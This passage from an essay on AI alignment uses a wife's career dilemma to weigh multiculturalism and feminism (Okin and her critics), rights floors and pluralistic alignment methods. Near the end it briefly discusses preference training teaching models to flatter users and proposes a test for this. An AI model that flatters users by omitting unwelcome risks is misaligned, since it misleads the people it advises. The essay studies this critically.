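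A company whose model advises people all over the world is a central power of a sort, so this argument counts against a model that tries to reform marriages. It also counts against one that promotes local norms, because Kukathas gives groups no right to outside support and thinks a tradition should survive only if its members choose to continue it. If a model tells a wife to resign because her community expects it, the company has taken a side in a disagreement within the community.

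### Okin's argument

Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher at Stanford, began the best-known dispute on this subject with her 1997 *Boston Review* essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?". *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (Okin, 1998) set out the argument in more detail. Okin challenged the liberal case for group rights, such as exemptions from general laws. Kymlicka had argued that people need a secure culture because it supports their self-respect and gives them meaningful lives to choose from. Okin asked whether this holds for women.

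Okin argued that protecting a group's practices usually affects women more than men, because religious and cultural minorities often care most about controlling the law on marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. She also claimed that one of the main aims of most cultures is men's control of women. Much of this control happens at home, where the law rarely reaches. A group may let women vote and hold office while parents give their daughters most of the housework and teach them to defer to men. Kymlicka would deny special rights to groups that discriminate openly by sex, but Okin thought virtually no culture, including the majority's, would pass his test if it also covered discrimination at home.

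Okin then used Kymlicka's reasoning against his conclusion. She argued that a girl's self-respect depends at least as much on her place within her culture as on whether the culture survives. A culture that forces a role on her also limits the choices it was supposed to provide. So when a minority is more patriarchal than the society around it, self-respect and freedom don't give its women a clear interest in preserving its culture. Okin wrote that they might be better off if the culture gradually became extinct or, preferably, changed to support women's equality. She acknowledged that racism against the group, or a need to protect its language, could count in favor of preserving the culture.

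A model's developer can set aside Okin's sentence about extinction, which attracted much of the criticism, because a model doesn't grant group rights or abolish cultures. Her point about the home matters more. A wife may ask a model for advice because everyone she can talk to at home agrees with her husband. If the model has learned to follow her community's norms, it will repeat what she has already heard.

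### Replies to Okin

Princeton University Press published the essay with a set of replies in 1999. Azizah al-Hibri, a scholar of Islamic law, titled her reply "Is Western Patriarchal Feminism Good for Third World/Minority Women?" She argued that Okin wrote from the dominant culture's viewpoint, relied on secondhand accounts of Islam, and confused religion with local custom. Muslim women can challenge a custom by appealing to the religious texts. If she is right, a model that treats a Muslim wife's faith as the obstacle to her career may be wrong about the faith, and may also deprive her of an argument her husband would respect.

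Bonnie Honig, a political theorist, objected that Okin treated very different practices as signs of the same thing. According to class notes from Rowan University, she thought Okin implied a slippery slope from veiling to murder. Honig pointed out that a veil can also help a woman work and move around in public. Parekh similarly notes that some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands wore headscarves partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. He adds that people in some societies treat young women as inferior but revere them as grandmothers, so a single judgement about "women" there would be misleading.

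Martha Nussbaum shared many of Okin's concerns but thought Okin gave too little weight to religion. She preferred what John Rawls called political liberalism, in which the state asks citizens to accept each other's equal rights but doesn't ask them to agree that an independent life is best. A woman could then choose a traditional marriage without the state regarding her choice as a mistake.

Okin, in *Susan Okin Responds*, denied wanting anyone to eliminate cultures and said she opposed only special rights to preserve them, but she conceded little else. She answered the suggestion that Orthodox Jewish women may see their separate role as equal in dignity by saying that Orthodox men thank God every morning for not making them women. She asked readers to imagine a religious group whose lighter-skinned members gave thanks for not having darker skin.

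Okin is more convincing than her critics about hidden inequality, and Parekh, one of those critics, agrees that many cultures are deeply sexist. But the critics make the stronger case on how well an outsider can interpret a practice. A model is also an outsider, and it usually has only a few sentences from the user to work with.

Spinner-Halev (2001) raises another objection in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, arguing that feminist critics should distinguish between oppressed groups and others. For example, a majority rewriting the family law of a minority it has mistreated is different from Israel reducing the power of Jewish religious leaders over Jewish divorces.

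Okin's 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims were furious that a court in a mostly Hindu country had interpreted Muslim law, and in 1986 the government passed an act meant to reverse the judgment. In 2017 the court struck down instant divorce by Muslim husbands, and this time the petitioners included Muslim women. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, which claims to speak for the community on such matters, had argued that the practice should be protected from the courts. A model meant to follow "Muslim opinion in India" would have had to choose between the board and the petitioners.

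### Protection from outsiders and control over members

Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions helps sort out such claims. An external protection limits what the wider society can do to a group, such as when a state reserves land for an indigenous people or funds schools in a minority's language. An internal restriction limits what the group's own members can do, such as when leaders stop women from studying or punish people who leave the faith. Kymlicka supports many external protections because they make minorities and the majority more equal. He generally opposes internal restrictions because they take away the choices that make a culture worth protecting.

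The same distinction applies to requests for local models. If the government of the United Arab Emirates asks for a ChatGPT that handles Emirati Arabic and covers Emirati law, the request is something like an external protection, since its citizens would otherwise depend on a product made for Americans. If it asked for a model that urged wives to obey their husbands, that would be closer to an internal restriction, although a wife could still ignore the advice. A single contract might include both requests under the heading of cultural values.

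In *Culture Constrains*, Halley cites the American case of *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. The Pueblo, a Native American tribe, gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. In 1978 the Supreme Court left the rule in place, largely to protect the tribe's self-government from federal judges. The same decision left Julia Martinez's children outside the tribe.

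For national minorities such as indigenous peoples, Kymlicka separates whether a rule is unjust from who may overturn it. In *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, he reports the argument that settler states never acquired the right to impose liberal norms on the peoples they conquered. This is a good reason for judges to hold back, but a weaker one for a model, because answering honestly when a woman in the tribe asks whether the rule is fair to her doesn't overturn it.

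The distinction also assumes that someone can say what the group's norms are. Uma Narayan, an Indian-born philosopher, argued in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) and a related essay that accounts of "the culture" often come from one faction within it. She describes how people with power label some changes as harmless and others as betrayal. Men may take up Western clothes, machines and careers without anyone accusing them of abandoning their culture, while people call a woman Westernised if she wants a say in her own marriage. Colonial officials also helped produce such accounts. They and Indian elites argued over *sati*, the burning of widows, as if it were a central Indian tradition, although most Indian communities never practised it.

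Critics of a culture can make the same mistake. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, complains that Okin gives "monolithic" descriptions of minority cultures, in which Hmong men kidnap brides and immigrant husbands murder wives. Minorities may also be less traditional than either side assumes. Kymlicka cites polls from Western democracies in which national minorities such as the Québécois support liberal principles as much as the majority does.

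A language model is likely to repeat a faction's account of a community, since it is trained on the text of whoever wrote about that community. Priests, officials, journalists and foreign scholars write far more about village marriage than village wives do. If a developer tells the model to respect Indian culture, the model has no independent way to check what they wrote against what the wives think.

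### A minimum for every woman

Even the philosophers who defend cultural groups accept that some protections should not depend on local norms. Parekh calls forced marriage evil on any conceivable moral ground and would demand respect for "certain basic rights, but go no further". Kukathas thinks courts are right to annul a marriage forced on the bride. This agreement supports a rights floor, a minimum protection that a model gives every user, whatever her community's norms. But all these philosophers were working at Western universities, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would accept.

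Nussbaum argues for the floor without relying on agreement between philosophers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she asks what a person is able to do and be, and lists ten capabilities that every government should secure up to a threshold. They include being safe from violence at home, planning one's own life, and being able to look for work on an equal basis with others. The aim is for people to have these abilities, whether or not they use them. For example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat.

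On this view, a wife must be able to keep her job if she wants to. A model that followed Nussbaum would tell her that the law lets her go on working, if it does, and would not help her husband force her out. If she then chose to stay at home, the model would not argue against it. The same minimum applies to the woman with the controlling partner, in Chinese as in English. It leaves open whether the wife should confront her husband or look for a compromise, as long as she remains free to refuse one.

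The United Nations adopted a more demanding standard in 1979, the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW). Article 5 requires states to work to change social and cultural patterns to eliminate practices based on stereotyped roles or on the idea that either sex is inferior. Article 16 requires equal rights for women and men in marriage and when it ends. The convention binds states, not companies, but nearly every country has joined it, so it is the best available evidence that a floor wouldn't be a purely Western invention.

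But Article 5 is too ambitious to be a minimum standard. If a model applied it to every conversation, it would have to argue against stereotyped roles even when a contented housewife asked for a recipe. Article 16 is closer to one, because a woman with equal rights in marriage can still live as traditionally as she likes.

Many governments have refused to accept Article 16 in full. According to Okin, states have entered more reservations, or formal exceptions, to CEDAW than to any other human rights treaty. She names India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel among the countries that objected to Article 16, mostly because their marriage law follows religious law. Morocco withdrew its reservation in 2011. With so many governments objecting, a developer can hardly claim that the whole world has agreed to equality in marriage.

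But a reservation records what a government wanted, and the women it affects may disagree. Okin adds that states made no such cultural exceptions to the 1965 convention on racial discrimination. Governments seem more willing to use culture as an excuse when women are the ones who lose. In its declaration on Articles 5 and 16, India promises not to interfere in the personal affairs of any community "without its initiative and consent", but doesn't say who can consent on the community's behalf.

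The reservations therefore weaken the case for a floor that includes full equality in marriage more than they weaken the case for a lower one. None of the objections to Article 16 that Okin describes defends violence against wives or denies that women should know their legal rights. A floor that covered safety, accurate legal information and the freedom to leave would be compatible with most of the reservations. Okin would have found it much too low, because a woman can have all three and still do all the housework.

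### When a woman says she wants less

Some women turn down even this minimum. A wife might write that she is happy to resign and that her husband should decide such things. Her wish could be an adaptive preference, a want formed because her options are limited. For example, a woman who has never had a realistic chance of a career may say she doesn't want one.

Philosophers disagree about how to treat such wishes. Older women in patriarchal cultures often defend the rules they grew up with. Okin suggests this is because rules that have shaped a person's whole life are hard to question, and because an older woman's standing may depend on having raised her daughters to obey. Parekh finds it patronising to treat women who reject feminism as indoctrinated, though he concedes that they often are. Kukathas sees a dilemma, because a reformer who dismisses a woman's preferences as products of her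 upbringing also denies her a say.

Serene Khader, an American philosopher, takes a position between these two in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She argues that a woman who accepts bad terms is usually still thinking for herself. The woman may be making the best trade she can, such as giving up wages to keep her home and her husband's support. Khader thinks a preference deserves suspicion when it conflicts with a person's basic well-being, she formed it under bad conditions, and she would probably not have formed it under better ones. Khader says outsiders should respond by learning more from her and widening her options rather than simply overruling her.

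A model could apply this to the wife who says she is happy to resign by asking whether she would still want to if her husband didn't object to her working, and what she would live on if the marriage ended. If she has savings and has wanted to leave the job for years, her preference probably isn't adaptive. If her husband has threatened to throw her out, she may be right to resign for now, but she also needs to know where she could go.

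In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019), Khader warns feminists against assuming that Western arrangements are the goal. People can oppose the oppression of women without believing that wives should be independent of their relatives or that couples should give up distinct roles. Western households may also be a poor model, since a wife who keeps her job and still does all the housework earns her own income but may work a much longer day.

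In Jeripity Venkata's audit, a high score for individualism could mean that a model protected the wife's freedom or that it merely assumed she should put herself before her family. By Khader's standard, advice to ask an aunt to negotiate with the husband could be good feminist advice where aunts have influence, although it would score as collectivist.

### All adults, women or young women

A developer that wants its model to follow local opinion above the floor needs to choose a reference group. In Egypt, Pew found that 92% of men and 58% of women would give men priority for scarce jobs, which averages to 75% if the sexes have equal weight. Switching the reference group from all adults to women would therefore lower the target by 17 points, even with no change in Egyptians' opinions.

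Young women might lower it further. They are the most likely to ask about work after marriage, and Okin wanted anyone negotiating with a cultural group to hear especially from them, because they usually have the most at stake. She also noted that they disagree among themselves, as Muslim girls in France did over the headscarf, so the average from a survey of young women would also hide a minority's views.

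The numbers also become less reliable as the group gets smaller. The World Values Survey interviewed about 1,470 people per country on average. If half were women, and a fifth of those were under 30, a typical country's sample would include about 150 young women.

| Reference group | Approximate number in a typical country | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,470 | ±3 points |
| Women | 735 | ±4 points |
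| Women under 30 | 150 | ±8 points |

These margins assume simple random samples and an evenly divided answer, and margins in real surveys are usually somewhat wider. Northern Ireland's small sample would include only about 45 young women. A developer could still detect a large difference between them and everyone else, but not a difference of ten points.

Each choice also needs a moral defence, which survey data cannot provide. Counting all adults assumes that husbands, and perhaps the whole society, have a stake in a marriage. Counting only women gives the decision to the people whose jobs are in question, but it includes mothers-in-law who may want the wife at home. Counting only young women favours those who will live longest with the result, but could leave a wife of 50 with advice suited to someone half her age.

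### Nationality compared with other traits

All three groups are still national, which assumes that nationality is the right place to start. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested how much nationality matters in Europe. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions about trust, politics, climate change, gay rights and personal values. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same questions in English. They asked each question 20 times and took each model's most common answer.

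The researchers then scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's. On a question with five possible answers, they divided the distance between the two answers by five and subtracted the result from 1. If a woman chose 2 and the model chose 4, the score was 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. They averaged her scores over all the questions to get her overall match with that model. The largest gaps in match between groups, averaged across the models, were between countries.

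| Groups compared (higher match first) | Gap in match |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The gap between women and men was about a twentieth of a step on a five-point question, and it favoured women in nine of the ten models. Zhang and colleagues also found a slight lean towards women's values in the four models they tested. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the gap they found may come from the questions on gay rights and gender equality, on which most models supported equal rights or refused to answer.

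The researchers tried to predict how closely each person matched the models, using country alone, 15 other traits such as sex, education, income and religion, and all of these together. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. This was at least as much as the 15 traits explained together. The differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of people, so income and schooling explain little of why Bulgarians match the models less than Swedes do.

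So nationality matters a good deal, and a developer can't replace it with a list of personal traits. But even the best predictions, which used country and all 15 traits, explained only 28% to 43% of the variation between people, depending on the model. How much country matters also depends on what the survey asks. On 21 questions about abstract values, such as how much a person resembles someone who values tradition, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium.

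The study measures how well people match models, not what people believe. Two Bulgarians can have the same low score even if one is more conservative than the model and the other more radical. The study also covers only Europe and Israel, and few of its questions concern women and men. Still, it shows why it can be hard to say which community a user belongs to. A Muslim woman in Stockholm belongs both to the country with the highest match and to the religious group with the lowest. Advice tuned to Swedish opinion could differ considerably from advice tuned to Muslim opinion, and she may not agree with either.

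### From an average to advice

Even so, suppose a developer had chosen a group and measured its opinion perfectly. If 75% of Egyptian adults think men have more right to scarce jobs, a model could match them in two obvious ways. It could side with the husband in three out of four conversations, so the advice a wife received would depend on luck. Or it could follow the majority every time, so the quarter who disagree would never hear their own view. Either approach would match the survey in some sense but ignore the wife's circumstances.

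The respondents also gave their opinion of men and women in general, without knowing how much this wife earns, whether she likes her work or how her husband treats her. Some of those who agreed might tell their own daughter to keep her job. Even if they all thought this wife should resign, that wouldn't give them the right to decide for her.

A survey average can improve the advice a model gives a married woman about her job if the model uses it as information about the people around her. If most men in her town think that a married woman who works takes a job away from a man, her employer may pass her over and her in-laws may be harder to persuade. The model can tell her to expect this and help her plan for it without treating the men's opinion as a reason for her to give way. A survey could also ask whether a wife, her husband or the couple together should decide about her job, but the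 answers would be another average, and the developer would still need a reason to follow it.

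## How one model could serve people who disagree about gender

A developer whose model advises wives in Cairo, Delhi and Toronto needs a rule for answering them, and a survey average can't provide one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed looking for principles that people with different morals could all accept as fair. Computer scientists have since described several ways for one model to handle disagreement. Depending on the proposal, the model would give quite different answers to the wife who wants to keep her job against her husband's wishes.

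### Gabriel's search for fair principles

Gabriel favours having a model follow moral principles rather than a user's instructions, preferences or interests. Instructions and preferences may be mistaken or harmful, and something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it. Moral principles can still leave room for a user's wishes within limits.

Preferences raise a problem for marriage advice because people also have preferences about how others should live. If a model simply added up everyone's preferences, a husband's wish that his wife stay at home would count against her wish to work, and so would the neighbours' wishes.

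Someone still has to choose the principles. Gabriel argues for principles that people can accept while keeping their own morals. A Catholic and a secular feminist, for example, might agree for different reasons that a model mustn't help a husband hide his wife's passport. Gabriel thinks developers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into a model. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live, as John Rawls held, so even a developer who found the true theory couldn't convince everyone, and the model would impose it on people who reject it.

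Such principles could come from what people around the world already accept. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended on different grounds. A model that followed human rights would treat the wife much as one that followed Nussbaum would. It would protect her right to work without telling her whether to defy both families or compromise. Gabriel concedes that the widely supported rights, those against harm, cover few situations. Rights to goods such as education give more guidance, but they have less support.

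He also considers letting each society's own principles of justice govern the models used there, but he thinks this works only up to a point. Ruling a territory doesn't give a government the right to decide how people there use AI, and a practice can be oppressive even if most people support it.

Another way is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. They wouldn't know whether they were the wife, her husband or his mother. Gabriel expects them to want AI that is safe and leaves people in control, and perhaps AI that helps the worst-off most.

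He doesn't discuss marriage, but the same reasoning seems to favour the wife. She could lose her income and much of her independence, while her husband would lose an arrangement he prefers. People who might turn out to be her would probably want a model to tell her that the choice is hers and explain how to protect herself financially if she resigns. But they might instead turn out to be women who want a traditional marriage, so they would have reason to reject a model that told every wife to put her career first.

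Gabriel's last suggestion is to combine people's views through a fair procedure. Work in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's views into one decision, has shown that every rule for doing this violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on a model's general principles. The model's advice to the wife would then depend on which principles the voters chose. If they chose "protect family harmony", the model might tell her to give way.

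### Testing the veil of ignorance

Gabriel later tested the veil of ignorance on real people with Weidinger, McKee and other colleagues. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four, in which some positions were much better than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-placed players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the best-placed. Participants chose which principle the assistant would follow, either before or after learning their own position.

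In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, participants who chose behind the veil, before they knew their position, had 2.6 and 2.2 times the odds of helping the worst-placed compared with those who knew it. The researchers then moved people to new positions and asked whether they would make the same choice. In one of these studies, among people who had chosen to help the worst-placed and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil had no clear effect in a smaller study that labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B".

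So people can choose more fairly when they don't know what they stand to gain. But the experiment hid only their positions in the game. They still knew their own moral beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a conservative and a feminist would choose the same principle for advice about marriage. The game also involved sharing trees, which are easier to share than authority in a household.

In 2025 Gabriel developed his argument with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle*. They object to the common aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless, because it gives too little guidance and doesn't justify a model's behaviour to the people it affects. They want models to follow principles chosen through fair processes, which they think could be complete and sensitive to context. The husband is one of the people affected, so a developer should be able to justify the model's advice to him too, even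 if he dislikes it.

### Whether agreed principles say enough

People can agree on a principle because each of them reads it differently. If everyone accepted that a model should treat spouses fairly, some would take this to mean that both earn and both clean, and others that the husband earns, the wife runs the home, and each respects the other's work. Gabriel reports a similar problem in a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness, but their authors, few of whom came from Africa or from South and Central America, disagreed about what the principles meant.

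Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied. Razeghi cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons people label for training, so the labellers have to choose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) likens these labellers to judges and argues that current methods give them too much unexamined discretion. In the wife's case, two labellers applying the same written principles will prefer different answers if one ranks her autonomy first and the other ranks her family ties first, and the model learns from whichever of them did the labelling.

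Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that even if the public chose a model's principles democratically, this wouldn't make its controversial decisions legitimate, because voters can't foresee how training will turn those principles into behaviour. They would rather treat models like unelected officials, who have to give reasons for their decisions and answer to institutions that voters control.

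Their main examples, such as criminal sentencing and organ transplants, are decisions that people can't ignore. A wife can ignore a model's advice, so it probably needs less justification, but she would still benefit from knowing the reasons for it. If the advice came with a note that it assumes the decision is hers alone, she could reject that assumption and ask again.

Agreement on a few basic principles is enough to settle some serious cases, such as a husband who asks for help forging his wife's resignation letter. But most questions about work and marriage don't involve force or fraud, and a developer needs more than those principles to handle them.

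### Giving every view, one view or a random view

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can respond when people disagree. With Overton pluralism, it presents all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. With steerable pluralism, the model answers from a specified viewpoint. With distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

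In a hypothetical country, 70% of adults think a wife should leave her job if her husband asks, and 30% think she should keep it if she wants to.

| Kind of pluralism | What one wife reads | What 1,000 wives with the same question read |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Both views, with the reasons for each | All read both views |
| Steerable | Advice from the specified viewpoint | The same advice, if the viewpoint is the same |
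| Distributional | One view, chosen at random | About 700 read that they should resign and 300 that they should stay |

Random matching is useful to a researcher estimating survey results, because 1,000 answers reproduce the 70/30 split, but a wife needs one answer that fits her marriage. With random matching, two wives with the same problem would get opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A wife who asked three times would get contradictory advice 63% of the time (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³).

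Sorensen and colleagues add that a model that matches a population's opinions also reproduces the harmful ones. If 5% of people thought a husband could beat a wife who refused to quit her job, the model would give that answer one time in twenty, unless the developer first removed unreasonable answers.

Post-training also seems to make models worse at this kind of matching. Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA to compare several models before and after post-training. The distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26. These models are now old, and the loss matters less to wives seeking advice than to pollsters.

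Overton pluralism, in which a model gives several perspectives, suits a wife who hasn't made up her mind. She could read why some people put a couple's unity before a career, and why others think a woman is safer with her own income. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system combined a main model with models of particular communities. But the wife in the audit had already said what she wanted, so other people's opinions would only partly answer her question.

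The developer also has to decide which views count as reasonable. If the minimum is 10% support, both views qualify in the invented country, but in a village where 95% of people think she should resign, her own view would not qualify. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, so that a fringe opinion doesn't look as common as a popular one. That works well for a dispute about facts, but telling her that 70% of the country agrees with her husband could just add to the pressure on her.

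Steering a model toward a particular viewpoint gives clearer guidance, but its effect depends on who chooses the viewpoint. If a woman asks how a devout Muslim might persuade her husband, the model can reason from within her faith. If the developer sets the viewpoint from her country, the model might tell her to resign from her job because of where she lives. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can obscure differences among the people they describe, and a label like "Egyptian" would hide the large gap between the views of Egyptian women and men.

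### Letting a panel rate the answers

Sorensen and colleagues also describe tests in which a panel rates possible answers and a formula combines the ratings. The result can depend on which formula is used. Suppose a panel of ten has the same 70–30 split and rates three answers from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Seven who think she should resign | Three who think she can stay | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
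| Resign | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Keep your job | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |
| The choice is yours, and here is how to discuss it | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 5 |

The average favours telling her to resign, while the lowest rating favours leaving the choice to her. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers both, in which n is the number of panel members and each r is one member's rating:

score = (sum of r^(1−α) / n)^(1/(1−α))

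When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest matters. When α is 1, the score is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten ratings. "Resign" then scores 4.7 and "the choice is yours" scores 5.5, so even a moderate concern for the least satisfied members changes the result.

A developer that favoured the least satisfied panel member would follow much the same principle as the players who helped the worst-placed in the harvesting game. But it is the wife who has to live with the answer, not the panel member who most dislikes it. If she isn't on the panel, its members could all agree and still be wrong about her.

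### Following the user's own values

A developer could avoid choosing a community by letting each user's values guide the advice she gets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats this personalisation as a form of steering. The wife in the audit wrote that she didn't want to give up her career, so the model would help her plan how to keep it. A woman who said raising children at home mattered most to her would get help leaving work on good terms. Neither would have to accept the average opinion of her country, and each could bring in her religion or relatives as much as she wanted.

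But the husband can use the same model. If it follows each user's values, it could tell his wife to stay in her job and tell him that he is right to want her at home. Each would then come to the argument with advice that supported their position. To serve both, the model needs at least one principle that stays the same whoever is asking, such as that neither spouse may force the other.

Flattery is a related risk. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, preference training will teach a model to agree. Jeripity Venkata's audit couldn't distinguish such agreement from respect for the wife's choice.

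Respecting a user's values should differ from flattery when the facts are unwelcome. Suppose a wife says that harmony matters most to her and that she will quit her job to get it. Advice that respects her values can still include a warning that the arguments may continue and that she would have no salary if the marriage ended. Flattering advice would praise her decision and leave out these risks. A researcher could test for flattery by changing only what the wife wants and checking whether the advice still includes the same risks.

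A wife's stated values may also be adaptive preferences, meaning that she has adjusted what she wants to the little she can have. Gabriel takes this worry from the economist Amartya Sen. A model that simply followed those values could help keep her deprived, and it would have written the letter accepting the partner's tracking.

Gabriel considers having AI follow the wishes a person would have if she were rational and well informed. This would help a wife who wrongly believes that the law lets her husband make her quit her job, but not one who knows the law and has learned to expect nothing better. With the second wife, a model would do better to ask about her circumstances, in line with Khader's advice, and keep a rights floor for the most dangerous cases.

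### Asking people what a model should do

Developers and researchers have also asked people directly how models should answer. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated 21 models in about 8,000 conversations. It links the ratings to each person's background, so researchers could check whether women and men prefer different advice.

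Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons of answers, made by people in five countries, including India and Brazil. In a related survey of 15,000 people, people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models did. This is a weakness of ordinary preference training, because if every answer on offer tells a wife to follow her own goals, a rater who disagrees has no way to show it. Meta's researchers therefore asked models for varied answers. The main published results from both datasets concern preferences in general, not gender roles.

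*OpenAI's Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Japan and Mexico. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would have given 50%.

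Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI gives no separate figure for marriage or gender roles, and its sample could hardly have supported one. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each other country. All participants could read English, so the study missed most people who would ask for advice only in Hindi or Swahili.

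OpenAI used the study to revise its Model Spec, but it looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. If Kenyan men and women had disagreed about what advice a model should give a wife, that would probably not have changed the rules. OpenAI suggests that it could one day offer several default settings based on different value systems.

A similar exercise by Anthropic raised a question closer to the wife's problem. As Schuster and Kilov describe it, about 1,000 Americans suggested and voted on rules for a chatbot, casting 38,252 votes. They agreed on most rules, but two groups of voters split over whether AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. The wife and her relatives have a similar disagreement, but about the good of the family rather than of society. Since this split appeared within one country, building a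 separate model for each country wouldn't remove it.

### How well models know each country's views

A model can take a community's viewpoint only if it has an accurate picture of that community. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent some countries better than others. The researchers asked nine open-weight models, from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5, to answer 160 World Values Survey questions as members of 2,420 groups in 59 countries. One such group might be Kenyan women aged 18 to 24. They compared each model's spread of answers with the real group's, scoring a perfect match as 1.

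The models' average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. To measure inequality, Jian and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the countries' scores by their mean. For GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model, the result was 0.049, so a typical country scored about 0.036 above or below the average. That gap is modest, but most of the models did better on richer countries with more internet use and worse on countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

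When answering for Iraqis, GLM-4-9B also came closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis' on more than half of the questions. Over 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the model predicted about 40% for both. If a wife in Baghdad asked such a model how people around her would see her dilemma, it might underestimate how much they rely on their relatives.

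When asked in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, Qwen2.5-72B predicted that all of them would choose freedom. When asked in Arabic, it predicted that 79% would choose security, and the real figure was 90%. But asking in the local language didn't help every model. Further training in Arabic raised accuracy by 3.4% for Morocco but lowered it by 1.2% for Jordan.

The most reliable improvement came from giving the model the group's real answers to three related questions. With one way of choosing the questions, GLM-4-9B's inequality measure fell from 0.049 to 0.026. A developer could supply survey results for the user's country so the model wouldn't have to rely on its training. All nine models are old, and Jian and colleagues' main results don't separate gender roles from other subjects.

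### Guidance, protection and room for the community

The proposals differ in how much they help the wife decide, how well they protect her, and how much room they leave for her community's view.

| Proposal | Guidance | Protection | Room for her community's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Little, unless someone uses force | Strong against force, weak against family pressure | Wide, within those rights |
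| Principles chosen behind a veil | Some | Probably strong, since anyone might turn out to be her | Some, but none for forcing that view on her |
| Principles chosen by vote | Depends on the winning principles | Weak if most voters side with her husband | Wide for the majority |
| All reasonable views | Some, but she has to weigh them | Depends on which views count as reasonable | Wide |
| Her community's view | Clear | Weak if her community sides with her husband | Wide for its dominant view |
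| A random view | Clear but arbitrary | Weak | In proportion to its support |
| Her own values | Clear | Good if she formed them freely, weak if she didn't | As much as she wants |

A developer can combine these approaches. The model could give every user the same minimum protection, follow each user's own values above that minimum, and describe the range of views to users who are undecided. It could use local opinion to help them anticipate how people will react. The model would tell the wife in the audit that the decision is hers and explain the relevant law. It would also help her prepare to talk to her husband, suggest a relative who might support her if she wants that, and warn her how both families may respond.

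Like Anthropic's constitution, this combination isn't neutral, because it starts from the individual. The developer can reply that the wife is the one who asked and would lose her job, and that her husband can ask for advice too. That reply is weaker if the couple can't pay the rent without her salary, because her choice then affects his life nearly as much as her own. In that case the model should help her work out terms they can both accept, even if she asked only how to get her way.
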